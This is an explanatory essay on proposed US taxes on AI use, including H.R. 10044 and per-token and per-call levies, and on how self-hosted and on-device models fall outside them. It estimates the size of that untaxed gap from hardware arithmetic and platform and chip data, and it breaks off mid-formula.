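# Self-hosted and on-device AI as gaps in AI deployment taxes

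## AI deployment taxes and the use they leave out

An AI deployment tax is a tax on the use of artificial intelligence models. It may be based on the number of units of text a model processes, the market value of those units, or the revenue a company earns by selling access to the model. A tax on training applies to the computing used to build a model, while a tax on profits does not depend on how much people use the product. Members of the US Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026, mainly to fund jobs and support for workers displaced by automation. A 2023 proposal for a small charge on each use was instead meant to discourage people from letting AI systems run unsupervised.

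Under most deployment taxes, the company that sells access to the model would pay the tax. That company already records usage for billing, so a tax office can start from its books. But some models are free to download, and a person can run one on a rented server, an office machine or a laptop without buying access, so there is no seller to tax. The size of this gap affects revenue. If the tax is meant to reduce danger, the gap also matters because the untaxed use may be the use that most needs discouraging.

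### Inference, weights and remitters

A developer trains a language model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware to answer prompts. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Models read and write in tokens, which are small units of text or other data, often a word or part of one. A business that connects its software to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, usually pays a set price per million tokens.

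Some developers keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders can use the models only through the developer's own service or a licensed partner's. Others release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone with the right hardware can download and run. Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on hardware the user owns or rents, without buying access from a model provider.

A corrective tax equals the harm that an activity imposes on other people. If an hour of some activity does five dollars of damage to the neighbours, a five-dollar tax makes the person responsible bear that cost, so they give the activity up when it is worth less than that to them. The remitter is the party that must hand the tax over to the state, though it need not bear the cost. For example, a fuel company remits petrol duty, but drivers pay most of it through the price at the pump. Tax authorities prefer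 a small number of large remitters that already keep accounts. AI developers fit that description well, but owners of gaming computers do not.

### Five ways to run a model

For tax purposes, a user can get tokens from a model in five ways, which differ in what the user buys and from whom.

1. The developer's API. The customer sends prompts to the company that built the model and pays by the token. A chat subscription is much the same thing for tax purposes.
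2. A third-party API for open-weight models. A hosting company downloads published weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access by the token. The developer may earn nothing from this.
3. Rented general-purpose hardware. The user rents a server from a compute provider, a company that rents out computing hardware, and loads a downloaded model onto it. The invoice is for hours of machine time, and it looks the same whether the customer runs a language model or a weather simulation.
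4. A private cluster. A company, university or government department runs the model on machines that it owns. Once it has bought them, its main outside payment is for electricity.
5. A consumer device. The model runs on a phone, laptop or desktop computer (on-device inference). An enthusiast may have downloaded it, or the manufacturer may have installed it before the sale.

Both kinds of API involve a sale of model access, which can be taxed. Running a model on rented hardware, a private cluster or a consumer device involves no such sale, so a tax on access misses it. Users can be in this gap without evading the tax. A hospital may self-host to keep patient records in the building, and a student may do it because the model is free.

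### From a brake on loops to a source of revenue

The idea of taxing API calls for safety goes back at least to 2023, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a short letter, *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*. Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each call to a language model. He compared it to a Tobin tax, a tiny levy on currency trades that makes rapid speculation unprofitable but hardly affects people changing money for a holiday. He thought chat was fairly safe because the model does nothing between messages, so the human can take as long as they like to think and can close the window. He worried about the growing number of people who ran models in fully automatic mode, with the output of one call triggering the next.

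A flat charge per call separates these two kinds of use without anyone having to ask what the user is doing. At one cent per call, for example, a person who exchanges fifty messages a day with a model would owe fifty cents a day, while the operator of a program that calls the model once a second would owe $864. Slesinsky also suggested a minimum reaction time, also at the API, so that models responding to each other could not move too fast for the people watching. He did not think the tax was necessary yet, because a call to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, already cost several cents, and that price discouraged heavy use. But he worried that tax law takes years to write and that prices would fall in the meantime.

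His letter doesn't specify who would collect the tax. The seller of the API is the obvious candidate, but there is no seller when someone runs a loop on their own computer. Slesinsky came close to this point in a footnote, where he noted that running a smaller model at home was cheaper than calling GPT-4. He mentioned two limits on this, that the smaller models were worse and that a computer busy running one can't do much else. The strength of his tax depends on those limits. If home models become good enough for the experiments he feared, a charge on API calls will no longer affect hobbyists running loops at home, who were a large part of the reason for the tax.

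By 2026 a tax on tokens was also being proposed to address AI's effect on jobs. Bill Gates and executives of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates both called for one, the labour-law blog OnLabor reported. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wage but can usually deduct the price of AI as a business expense, and a token tax would offset the advantage this gives AI over workers. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wanted the money to go to people who lose their jobs. His *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* argues that even if new jobs eventually replace the old ones, they will come at different times and go to different people, and support in between will cost real money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that DuckDuckGo was willing to pay 10%.

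Proposals multiplied in Congress over the summer. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* lists Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public wealth fund, which would take a one-time stake in the largest AI companies; Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on the receipts of data-centre operators; and a House bill to tax the electricity that data centres consume. Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed taxing usage itself. He argued in The American Prospect, a political magazine, that this would be practical to administer because AI companies already track usage to know what to charge their largest customers. This is a good argument for taxing the two API routes, but it doesn't apply to the other three, where there is no customer to charge and usage often isn't counted.

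### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044) in the House on 6 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and it went to the Committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to the bill's official record (U.S. Congress, 2026). The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor, which would fund jobs in areas such as construction, child care and elder care.

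The tax has a two-part base. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, describes one amount that depends on tokens and another that depends on transactions, with the taxpayer owing whichever is larger. For the token amount, the tax office would take the fair market value of the tokens processed and multiply it by a token percentage. For the transaction amount, it would take the payments received for AI services, add covered transactions with related parties, and multiply the sum by a transaction percentage. Covered transactions are thus certain dealings between affiliated companies, and including them presumably stops a developer from selling cheaply to its own subsidiary. The percentages start at 2% for tokens and 3% for transactions while unemployment is at or below 5%, on a measure (U-4) that also counts people who have given up looking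 for work. They rise when unemployment rises. At the starting rates the tax T is

T = max(0.02 × V, 0.03 × R)

where V is the fair market value of the tokens processed and R is the revenue from AI services plus covered transactions.

TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reproduces part of a New York Times interview in which Casar says the rule is meant to stop companies from gaming the system by changing what counts as a token. The token amount exceeds the transaction amount only when V is more than one and a half times R. A company that sells all its tokens at the market price has V equal to R, so it always pays the 3%. The token amount applies when a company processes many tokens that it does not sell, for example through a free chatbot or its own staff's use of the model. Suppose a developer processes tokens worth $100 million, sells half of them at the market price and gives the rest away.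 It owes the token amount of $2 million, because the transaction amount is only $1.5 million.

This matters for self-hosting because a self-hoster processes tokens but sells none. If a hospital runs tokens worth $1 million through its own machines, R is zero and the formula gives $20,000. Where a third-party host sells access to the same open-weight model, its price list could be used to value the tokens. So the base of H.R. 10044, unlike a surcharge on invoices, could include self-hosted use. The hospital would owe the tax only if it is a covered person, meaning someone liable to pay.

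According to PRIA, covered persons are those who develop, sell access to or modify qualifying foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks), with exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, gives the sponsors' additional rule for open-weight models, under which the company deploying the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Together, these definitions give the following result for the five routes.

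| Route | Who might be liable | Does the tax apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer | Yes |
| Third-party API for open-weight models | The host, or the company that uses the host | Probably, but the remitter is unclear |
| Rented general-purpose hardware | The customer; the compute provider sells only machine time | Yes for a company that cuts workforce costs; otherwise unclear or no |
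| Private cluster | The owner of the cluster | Yes for a company that cuts workforce costs; otherwise unclear or no |
| Consumer device | The owner, an employer or the maker of an installed model | No for ordinary private use; unclear for employers and makers |

When a third party offers an open-weight model through an API, the word "deploying" makes it unclear who owes the tax. A host that serves the model to thousands of customers is a covered person because it sells access. But the host does not use the model to cut its own workforce costs. Its customers may, and on a literal reading of the open-weight rule, each customer that does would owe the tax instead. A tax office would much rather collect from the host. If the final rules made the customers liable, there would be no natural party to remit the tax on their behalf.

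For rented hardware and private clusters, the bill relies on a test of purpose, namely whether the model is used to reduce workforce costs. A company that self-hosts a model to draft letters, dismisses nobody, and leaves two posts empty when their holders retire may well meet that test. A law firm that keeps all its staff and takes on a third more work has arguably reduced its cost per case but not its total wage bill. To decide such cases, an official would need to know that the model exists and what the firm would have spent on staff without it, neither of which is needed to tax an API seller's revenue.

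The word "modify" could make the tax much broader than the purpose test does. Self-hosters often fine-tune a model by training it a little further on their own data, or compress its weights to fit on a smaller machine. Both steps modify the model in the ordinary sense of the word. If both count, a great many self-hosters would become covered persons just by preparing a model for use, including some who have never considered replacing a worker. It seems more likely that the drafters had in mind companies that build commercial products from other firms' weights. Where the line is drawn between these readings would determine whether a fair part of self-hosted use is taxed.

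Consumer devices mostly fall outside these taxes, because a private person running a model at home is not a company and saves no payroll. Two cases are harder to classify. If an employer installs an open-weight model on staff laptops, the same purpose test seems to apply as for a private cluster. If a phone maker ships its own model with each handset, it may be a covered person because it has developed a foundation model, but the tokens are generated on hardware that the customer owns. If the customer's phone counts as the processor, the maker has processed no tokens. The maker may still have received money for the phone, in which case someone has to determine how much of the price was for AI.

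H.R. 10044 is at an early stage. PRIA lists no roll-call votes on it and one further sponsor, Ro Khanna, who joined on 20 August. Semafor noted in its August coverage of Casar's campaign that House Democrats were in the minority but were eager to pursue AI regulation in 2027 if they won the chamber in the autumn elections. The definitions may therefore change a good deal before any vote. They are still useful to study, because any other legislature that bases a tax on AI companies' billing records will have to write a rule for people who use AI without being billed.

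### Taxing final consumption, and other designs

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), by three researchers at the University of Oxford, defines a narrower version, the token tax, as a usage-based surcharge on inference at the point of sale. The tax is a percentage of the provider's bill, so at a rate of 10%, the government would receive ten cents for each dollar of tokens sold. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, wherever the servers are, so that countries without their own AI companies also gain. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay, and compute providers would check the token counts.

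The tax would fall only on final consumption. Irwin and colleagues exempt intermediate use, such as a chatbot that one business sells to another. They follow a common view in public finance that taxing what firms use to produce other things distorts how they produce, while taxing final consumption does less damage to investment. Across the five routes, the tax would therefore apply to households that buy model access from a large developer or host, but not to the gap or to much business use on the API routes.

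Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that self-hosting is an unsolved problem for their plan. They worry that a company could avoid APIs and run open models internally, where the regulator can't see them, and they recommend research on monitoring hardware to detect such companies. This worry is hard to reconcile with their exemption for intermediate use. If a company that self-hosts a model for bookkeeping bought the same tokens through an API, the purchase would seem to count as a business input and go untaxed, so the company would have no tax to escape. The worry makes sense only if the exemption is narrower than it sounds, or if the company uses the self-hosted model to serve consumers and would otherwise have to buy taxable tokens.

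The exemption would be hard to defend in a corrective tax. If a careless autonomous agent can do damage outside the firm that runs it, the damage is the same whether the firm's customers are households or businesses. Similarly, nobody exempts a factory from a pollution tax because it sells to other factories. A tax designed to discourage dangerous use therefore differs on this point from one designed to leave production undisturbed, even though both count tokens and bill the provider.

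The investor Mark Cuban has also proposed a token tax. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman objected to the token as a unit, telling Cuban that a million tokens might be spam or might be valuable legal analysis. Providers also split text into tokens differently, and the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and ten to fifteen times as many in some less common languages. A flat charge per token would tax some speakers several times as heavily as others for the same conversation. Irwin and colleagues accept that the token is not a standard measure and propose separate rates for different model families and languages. H.R. 10044 partly avoids this problem by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number. Friedman's objection applies at least as strongly to a tax on risk, since harm per token surely varies as much as value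 per token.

By late September Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had introduced his own bill. According to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), the companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. A large firm that self-hosts might well be one of those companies, so such a tax could reach further than a tax on sellers, though it could hardly cover a household running AI on a laptop.

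Changing the unit does not close the gap. A legislature could tax tokens, arithmetic operations or seconds of processor time, and a private cluster produces all of them, but it has no seller who must count them to get paid. Folding AI into an existing sales tax does not help much either. Bray, one of the experts in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, opposes a special AI excise and would prefer to extend value-added tax to digital services it does not yet cover. But value-added tax also applies only to sales, so it would cover the rental of a server or the purchase of a laptop at the same rate whether or not the machine ever runs a model.

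### The same collection method in a tax on risk

Most of these proposals aim to raise revenue, address job losses, or both. None of the congressional bills has Slesinsky's purpose. Critics have mostly focused on the same aims. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, deny that the tax code needs an "apocalypse clause", and the Brookings economists whom Leddy cites would rather reform capital taxation generally than tax AI specifically. It would be unfair to fault H.R. 10044 for not reducing risks its sponsors did not set out to reduce. The question here is what would happen if a government used the bill's collection method, or that of Irwin and colleagues, for a corrective tax.

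A gap in the tax base affects revenue taxes and corrective taxes differently. Suppose a tenth of all tokens come from self-hosted models and are worth as much per token as the rest. A revenue tax on API sales then raises about a tenth less than it would if it covered them, and the government can accept the loss or raise the rate a little. The loss for a corrective tax depends on how people use those tokens. If hospitals use them to draft letters, the tax still covers nearly all of the danger. If most people who run unsupervised agents or want no provider watching them use self-hosted models, the tax covers a much smaller share of the danger than of the tokens.

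Raising the rate can repair a revenue tax up to a point, but it can make a corrective tax worse. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that raising money and slowing AI conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces use shrinks its own base, while a tax that raises real money probably does little to slow AI. A corrective tax is meant to change behaviour, so a shrinking base can be a sign of success, but it can also mean that users have moved the same work onto their own machines. A government cannot tell which has happened from API providers' sales figures.

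The open-weight rule in H.R. 10044 is the only provision in these bills that tries to cover the use they otherwise leave out. Its test suits its purpose, since a company that saves wages by running a free model might reasonably be asked to share that gain with a jobs programme. But the test is unrelated to how dangerous the use is. A fraudster who uses a downloaded model to write convincing emails to pensioners has no payroll to reduce, and neither does a hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight.

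## What it takes to run a model outside taxable providers, and how much is run there

A hobbyist can leave an agent running at home overnight only if the model fits in the computer's memory and the computer produces tokens fast enough to be useful. Both conditions can be checked for any given machine with simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic shows why one busy office server can produce as many tokens as a thousand laptops, so it is hard to judge the size of the gap from the number of machines. Nobody has counted the tokens that self-hosters process, but researchers have counted several related things that allow some reasoning about the untaxed share, s, the share of all tokens that comes from rented general-purpose hardware, private clusters and consumer devices.

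### Fitting a model into memory

A machine needs room for the model's weights and for the conversation in progress:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Self-hosters can round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which is called quantisation. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits but 15 GB at 4 bits, so the rounded version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 500 GB even at 4 bits, which usually requires a server with several data-centre chips, such as eight Nvidia H100s with 80 GB each.

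Rounding a model's weights makes it slightly worse. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models at different precisions and found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each halving of the bits per weight. One of these was Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a set of graduate-level questions, it scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits, where its weights take up 7 GB. The 4-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 48.5% at 16 bits, where its weights take up 8 GB. Someone with 8 GB to spare therefore does at least as well with the heavily rounded bigger model as with the smaller one at full precision.

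The working memory holds a record of every earlier token in the conversation, so the model doesn't have to reprocess them for each new word. An illustrative 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number. The record therefore grows by 2 × 48 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.2 MB, with each token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens adds 6.3 GB to the 15 GB of weights, which still fits on the 24 GB card. At 50,000 tokens the record reaches 9.8 GB, and the total no longer fits. An agent that works for hours and keeps everything it has read will reach this limit long before a person asking short questions does.

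These limits are loosening. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculate that the memory of consumer hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. They also mention a Dell desktop workstation with 748 GB of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter with room for long conversations. Few households will buy one, but a small company could keep one in its office.

### One user and many users

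To produce a token, the chip has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. When it serves one person, it spends more time on this reading than on the calculations. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A card that reads 1,000 GB per second can go through 15 GB of weights about 67 times a second, so it produces at most about 67 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. The table applies the same calculation to hardware that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested. The memory and bandwidth figures are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated.

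| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest model at 4 bits, before working memory | Ceiling for one user of a 15 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 16 billion parameters | Does not fit |
| Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 (workstation card, 2019) | 24 GB | 672 GB/s | 48 billion | 45 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada (workstation card) | 48 GB | 960 GB/s | 96 billion | 64 tokens/s |
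| Apple Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 256 billion | 36 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200 (data-centre chip) | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 282 billion | 320 tokens/s |
| Nvidia B200 (data-centre chip) | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 384 billion | 533 tokens/s |

Real machines run slower than these ceilings, but their relative speeds closely follow bandwidth. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same 4-billion-parameter model, rounded to 4 bits, on three of these devices. The phone took 37 seconds per query. The Mac, with 9 times the phone's bandwidth, answered about 10 times as fast, and the RTX 6000 Ada, with 16 times the bandwidth, answered about 15 times as fast as the phone.

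Many recent models partly avoid the limit by using only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits it still needs 15 GB of memory, but it reads only 1.5 GB per token, so the ceiling on the 1,000 GB/s card rises from 67 to about 670 tokens a second. This design suits a machine like the Mac in the table, which has a lot of memory relative to its bandwidth. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight mixture of experts from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, needs about 60 GB at 4 bits and runs comfortably on the Mac.

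A server can also share each reading of the weights among many users. If 64 users send requests at the same moment, the chip reads the weights once and moves all 64 answers forward by one token. On the 1,000 GB/s card, each user could in principle still get 67 tokens a second, or about 4,300 in total. The gain is smaller in practice, because the calculations eventually take longer than the reading and every conversation needs its own working memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous queries on a B200 from 1 to 64. Its power draw rose from 255 to 883 watts, but the energy per query with an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Those figures imply that the chip answered about 41 times as many queries an hour.

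A server is far cheaper per token than a laptop with one user, partly because it can read the model's weights once for many people's queries. By the same study's figures, a Mac answering one query at a time uses about 28 times as much processor energy per correct answer as a B200 answering 64 at once, with both running the same 8-billion-parameter model. The laptop also sits idle most of the day, while a provider with customers in every time zone can keep its chips busy.

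A private cluster doesn't have to share this handicap. A hospital with thousands of staff can fill its server with simultaneous requests during working hours, and a bank that sorts documents overnight can keep its server full around the clock. At 4,300 tokens a second, a server would produce as much text in a day as about 1,500 home computers each running for an hour at 67 tokens a second. A hobbyist can get some of the same advantage by running many agents at once on one card. Most of the tokens in the gap could therefore come from a fairly small number of well-used servers, even if nearly all the people in it are hobbyists.

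### Tokens that pass through API platforms

The best public token counts come from companies that pass requests on to many providers. OpenRouter, the best known, gives developers access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers through a single account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The study uses records of which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens it took, but not the prompts or answers. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Models from Chinese developers accounted for much of the growth. Their weekly share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and came close to 30% in some weeks of 2025.

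None of those tokens counts toward the gap, because every request went through one of the two taxable API routes. The study is still relevant because self-hosting requires an open-weight model, and OpenRouter's traffic shows how often developers choose one when switching takes almost no effort.

A third probably overstates even that preference across the whole market. People who want only ChatGPT or Claude have little reason to sign up for a marketplace of 300 models. OpenRouter is also small. A blog post by two members of the team, also titled *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), puts its traffic at just over 1 trillion tokens a day and that of OpenAI's API at about 8.6 trillion. If nearly all of OpenAI's traffic went to closed models, adding it to OpenRouter's would cut the open-weight share from a third to about 3.5%. That figure is too low because it leaves out the Chinese developers'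 own APIs and the hosting companies that sell directly to customers.

But the study can also understate self-hosting. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter over the year, but Aubakirova and colleagues warn against concluding that people use them less. Self-hosters favour small models, and when a developer moves one from OpenRouter to a laptop, the data no longer include that use. Total use of small models may have grown while their share on the platform shrank.

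The way people use open-weight models on OpenRouter gives some reason to suspect that they also use them a good deal elsewhere. About half of the open-weight tokens went to roleplay, meaning character chat, interactive fiction and games. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for this because they are often less constrained by content filters. People who dislike filters may also dislike going through a company at all, and a graphics card that holds a 30-billion-parameter model is enough for good storytelling. Programming made up another 15–20% of the tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues say that many developers also run open models locally for coding to avoid API costs, though they can't tell from their data how many do.

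Newer figures show a higher share for open-weight models. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which summarises a Mozilla report, puts them at more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in 2026. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar service for software already in use by customers, and its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts open-weight models at 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April. A share that nearly triples in two months is an unreliable basis for forecasts, and OpenRouter and Vercel have the same kind of self-selected customers. The investor Tunguz, who also uses OpenRouter's data, cautions that open models still make up only a fraction of all inference.

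Vercel's figures also show why it matters whether a tax is based on tokens or on their value. Those 29% of tokens brought in less than 4% of the spending, so an open-weight token on its platform cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as a closed one. If a tenth of all tokens are self-hosted and each is worth a tenth of the average taxed token, then 10% of tokens go untaxed but only about 1% of value does. In that case, a tax on market value, like the one in H.R. 10044, would lose very little revenue.

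Company surveys can ask about machines that nobody bills, which the platforms miss, but their answers are an imprecise measure of how much AI runs on those machines. If a survey asks "Do you use open-weight models?", the firms that answer yes will include those that buy the models from a hosting company as well as those that run them on their own servers, so the result overstates the gap. Surveys also tend to count firms or projects rather than usage. A bank's whole customer-service system then counts the same as a trial with three users, which can skew the estimate in either direction. Managers also can't report what employees run on their own laptops without telling anyone, and this omission leads surveys to understate the gap.

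### Machines and downloads

Unlike platform data, download counts include private users, but they don't distinguish them from other users. A hosting company that sells access by the token downloads the same files as a hobbyist. Automated systems may download a model again each time they start a new server, and many people download a model and try it only once. All of this inflates the count. But a company can also download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, and a model that comes installed on a phone is never counted as a download. Nobody can convert downloads into tokens without knowing how long each copy runs.

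SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) gives a firmer count of one unusual group, the computers running Ollama that an internet scan can detect. Ollama is a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, a firm that maps devices on the internet, and found 175,108 of these computers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third turned up only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and made up roughly three quarters of all sightings.

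The scan finds only computers that accept Ollama requests from the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and the owner has to change a setting before anyone else can reach it. The scan therefore misses everyone who kept the default setting, everyone behind a firewall, and everyone who uses different software. It must greatly undercount self-hosters, though nobody knows by what factor. Home internet addresses change, so the scan may also count some computers more than once, but this error is smaller.

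The scan is better evidence of what self-hosting looks like than of how much of it there is. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the quantised versions on these machines used 4 bits, and that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 bits, weights of that size take up 4 to 7 GB, as one would expect given the memory of ordinary computers. About a third of the machines were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, and another third were on home and telecom networks. The scan therefore includes many rented machines and consumer devices, but it misses most private clusters behind company firewalls.

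The researchers did not measure tokens, but an illustrative calculation gives a sense of the possible scale. Suppose each of the 23,000 steady machines produces 67 tokens a second for 5% of the day and reads 15 tokens of input for each token it writes, the average ratio that Aubakirova and colleagues found on OpenRouter. (Input is fast to process because all of it is available at the start, so the machine can handle many tokens each time it reads the weights.) Together, the machines would handle about 107 billion tokens a day, or a little over 1% of the traffic on OpenAI's API in late 2025. The scan data cannot establish what share of all such machines these 23,000 represent. If they are one in ten, the total is about 12% of that traffic, and if they are one in a hundred, it is more than OpenAI's entire API traffic.

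The popularity of agent software is an even looser guide to how much AI runs locally. Saad-Falcon and colleagues take a wave of free personal agents, built to run on the user's own device, as a sign of growing interest in local AI. The best known, OpenClaw, had more than 131,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026, though a star is little more than a bookmark. But an agent can run on a device while its model runs somewhere else. Picoclaw, another agent on their list, uses less than 10 MB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, 10 MB holds 20 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the models in the Ollama scan have. Picoclaw must therefore be sending its prompts to a model on another machine, and if that machine belongs to an API provider, the tokens are taxable.

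Specialised AI chips are easier to track, because a few companies make them and report their sales. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses those reports and analysts' estimates to work out who owns the chips. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

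The other 29% is an unreliable estimate of the gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so the 29% leaves out servers that self-hosters rent from Amazon, for example. It also includes smaller cloud companies that rent chips to the big AI developers, which makes it too high. The data exclude phones, laptops and gaming computers, so they don't show how much AI runs on consumer devices.

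The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that the five developers with the most computing power had the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total in operation at about 16 million, assuming that new chips take three months to install, which leaves about 10 million outside the five. If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and the remainder to about 6 million.

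Most of that remainder is probably not self-hosting. It includes smaller AI developers, hosting companies that sell open-weight models by the token, the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta and Google, and models for images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI does not break it down, so it gives only an upper limit on self-hosting in data centres, probably well above the true amount.

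### Work that could move to a local machine

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how much of what people ask AI could be answered on their own hardware. They gave about a million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and nearly all the rest reasoning questions, to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. For 88.7% of the queries, at least one local model gave a good enough answer. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so for 71.3%, compared with 48.7% for the best local model of 2024 and 23.2% for the best of 2023.

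The 88.7% slightly overstates what local models can do, because reaching it would require a user to keep more than 20 models and know in advance which would do best on each query. Even the 71.3% requires a machine with 60 GB or more of free memory. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, reached 57.5%, and a 4-billion-parameter model running at 4-bit precision on the iPhone reached only 38%. For the ChatGPT prompts, "good enough" meant that another language model judged the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, which is itself an open-weight model. Results also varied a lot by subject. In architecture and engineering, local models could handle nearly all the everyday chat but only about 41% of the reasoning questions.

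Agent tasks are a harder test, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried only 245 multi-step tasks, which they describe as a sanity check. On 80 command-line tasks, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on a Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight H100s, but the Mac took about 11 times as long. That delay would frustrate someone waiting for the result, but it matters much less to a hobbyist who runs the agent overnight.

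These percentages describe what people could do, so none of them can serve as an estimate of s. Saad-Falcon and colleagues start from the observation that frontier models in central data centres handle most queries. A large majority of users who could run a model at home for everyday questions evidently don't, and free chatbots in the browser give them little reason to.

88.7% is not a ceiling on s either. It is a share of queries, whereas a tax would be based on tokens, and a request for help with a large program can use more than 20,000 tokens while a request for a birthday message uses fifty. Long programming jobs are among the tasks people are least likely to move to a laptop, so 88.7% is too high as a share of tokens. But it also excludes private clusters and rented servers, which can run models far too big for any laptop. And the models date from October 2025 or earlier, so newer ones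 could probably handle a larger share.

### A range for the untaxed share

Since no measurement gives s directly, the most transparent approach is to build it from two quantities. Let o be the open-weight share of all tokens that companies sell through APIs or serve through their own chatbots. Let g be the number of tokens that self-hosters process for every open-weight token in that total. Then

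s = og ÷ (1 + og)

The platform data put some limits on o. Vercel's 29% in June 2026 is probably too high for the whole market, because many people go directly to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The 3.5% from combining OpenRouter with OpenAI's API in late 2025 is probably too low. A range of 5% to 30% seems fair. There is no real evidence for g, so the values in this table are illustrative. They range from one self-hosted token for every four hosted open-weight tokens to three for every one.

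| Open-weight share of hosted tokens | g = 0.25 | g = 1 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o = 5% | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 13% |
| o = 30% | s = 7% | s = 23% | s = 47% |

Epoch AI's chip estimates allow a rough check on the high values. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If the other four big developers did the same, the five used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for inference. If self-hosters got as many tokens per chip as these developers, they would need at least 2.8 million H100-equivalents to produce 47% of all tokens. That is more than a quarter of the computing power outside the five, which seems unlikely given how many other uses those chips have. To produce 23%, they would need about 0.9 million, which is a lot but not absurd. The assumption about tokens per chip is weak, though. Self-hosters tend to run smaller models, which raises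 tokens per chip, but they also leave their machines idle more often, which lowers it. Consumer devices also produce tokens without using data-centre chips.

No range for s can be defended as a measurement. As an assumption for calculations, 1% to 25% fits the evidence for 2026, and 10% is a convenient round number in that range, though no better supported than nearby values. The upper end is less certain than the lower, because companies may be keeping large private clusters busy day and night. None of these measures would detect that, and s could then be well above 25%.

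## How a tax changes the choice between an API and self-hosting

The range for s describes 2026, before any of the proposed taxes has become law. A tax on API sales would raise s, because it would make API tokens more expensive without changing the cost of self-hosting. How much s would rise depends largely on how close API customers already are to the point where self-hosting saves money.

### The break-even point

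A rented server costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. Suppose it costs H dollars an hour and can produce v tokens per second at full load. If the user needs only a share u of that output (the utilisation), the server produces 3,600 × v × u tokens an hour, and each million tokens costs

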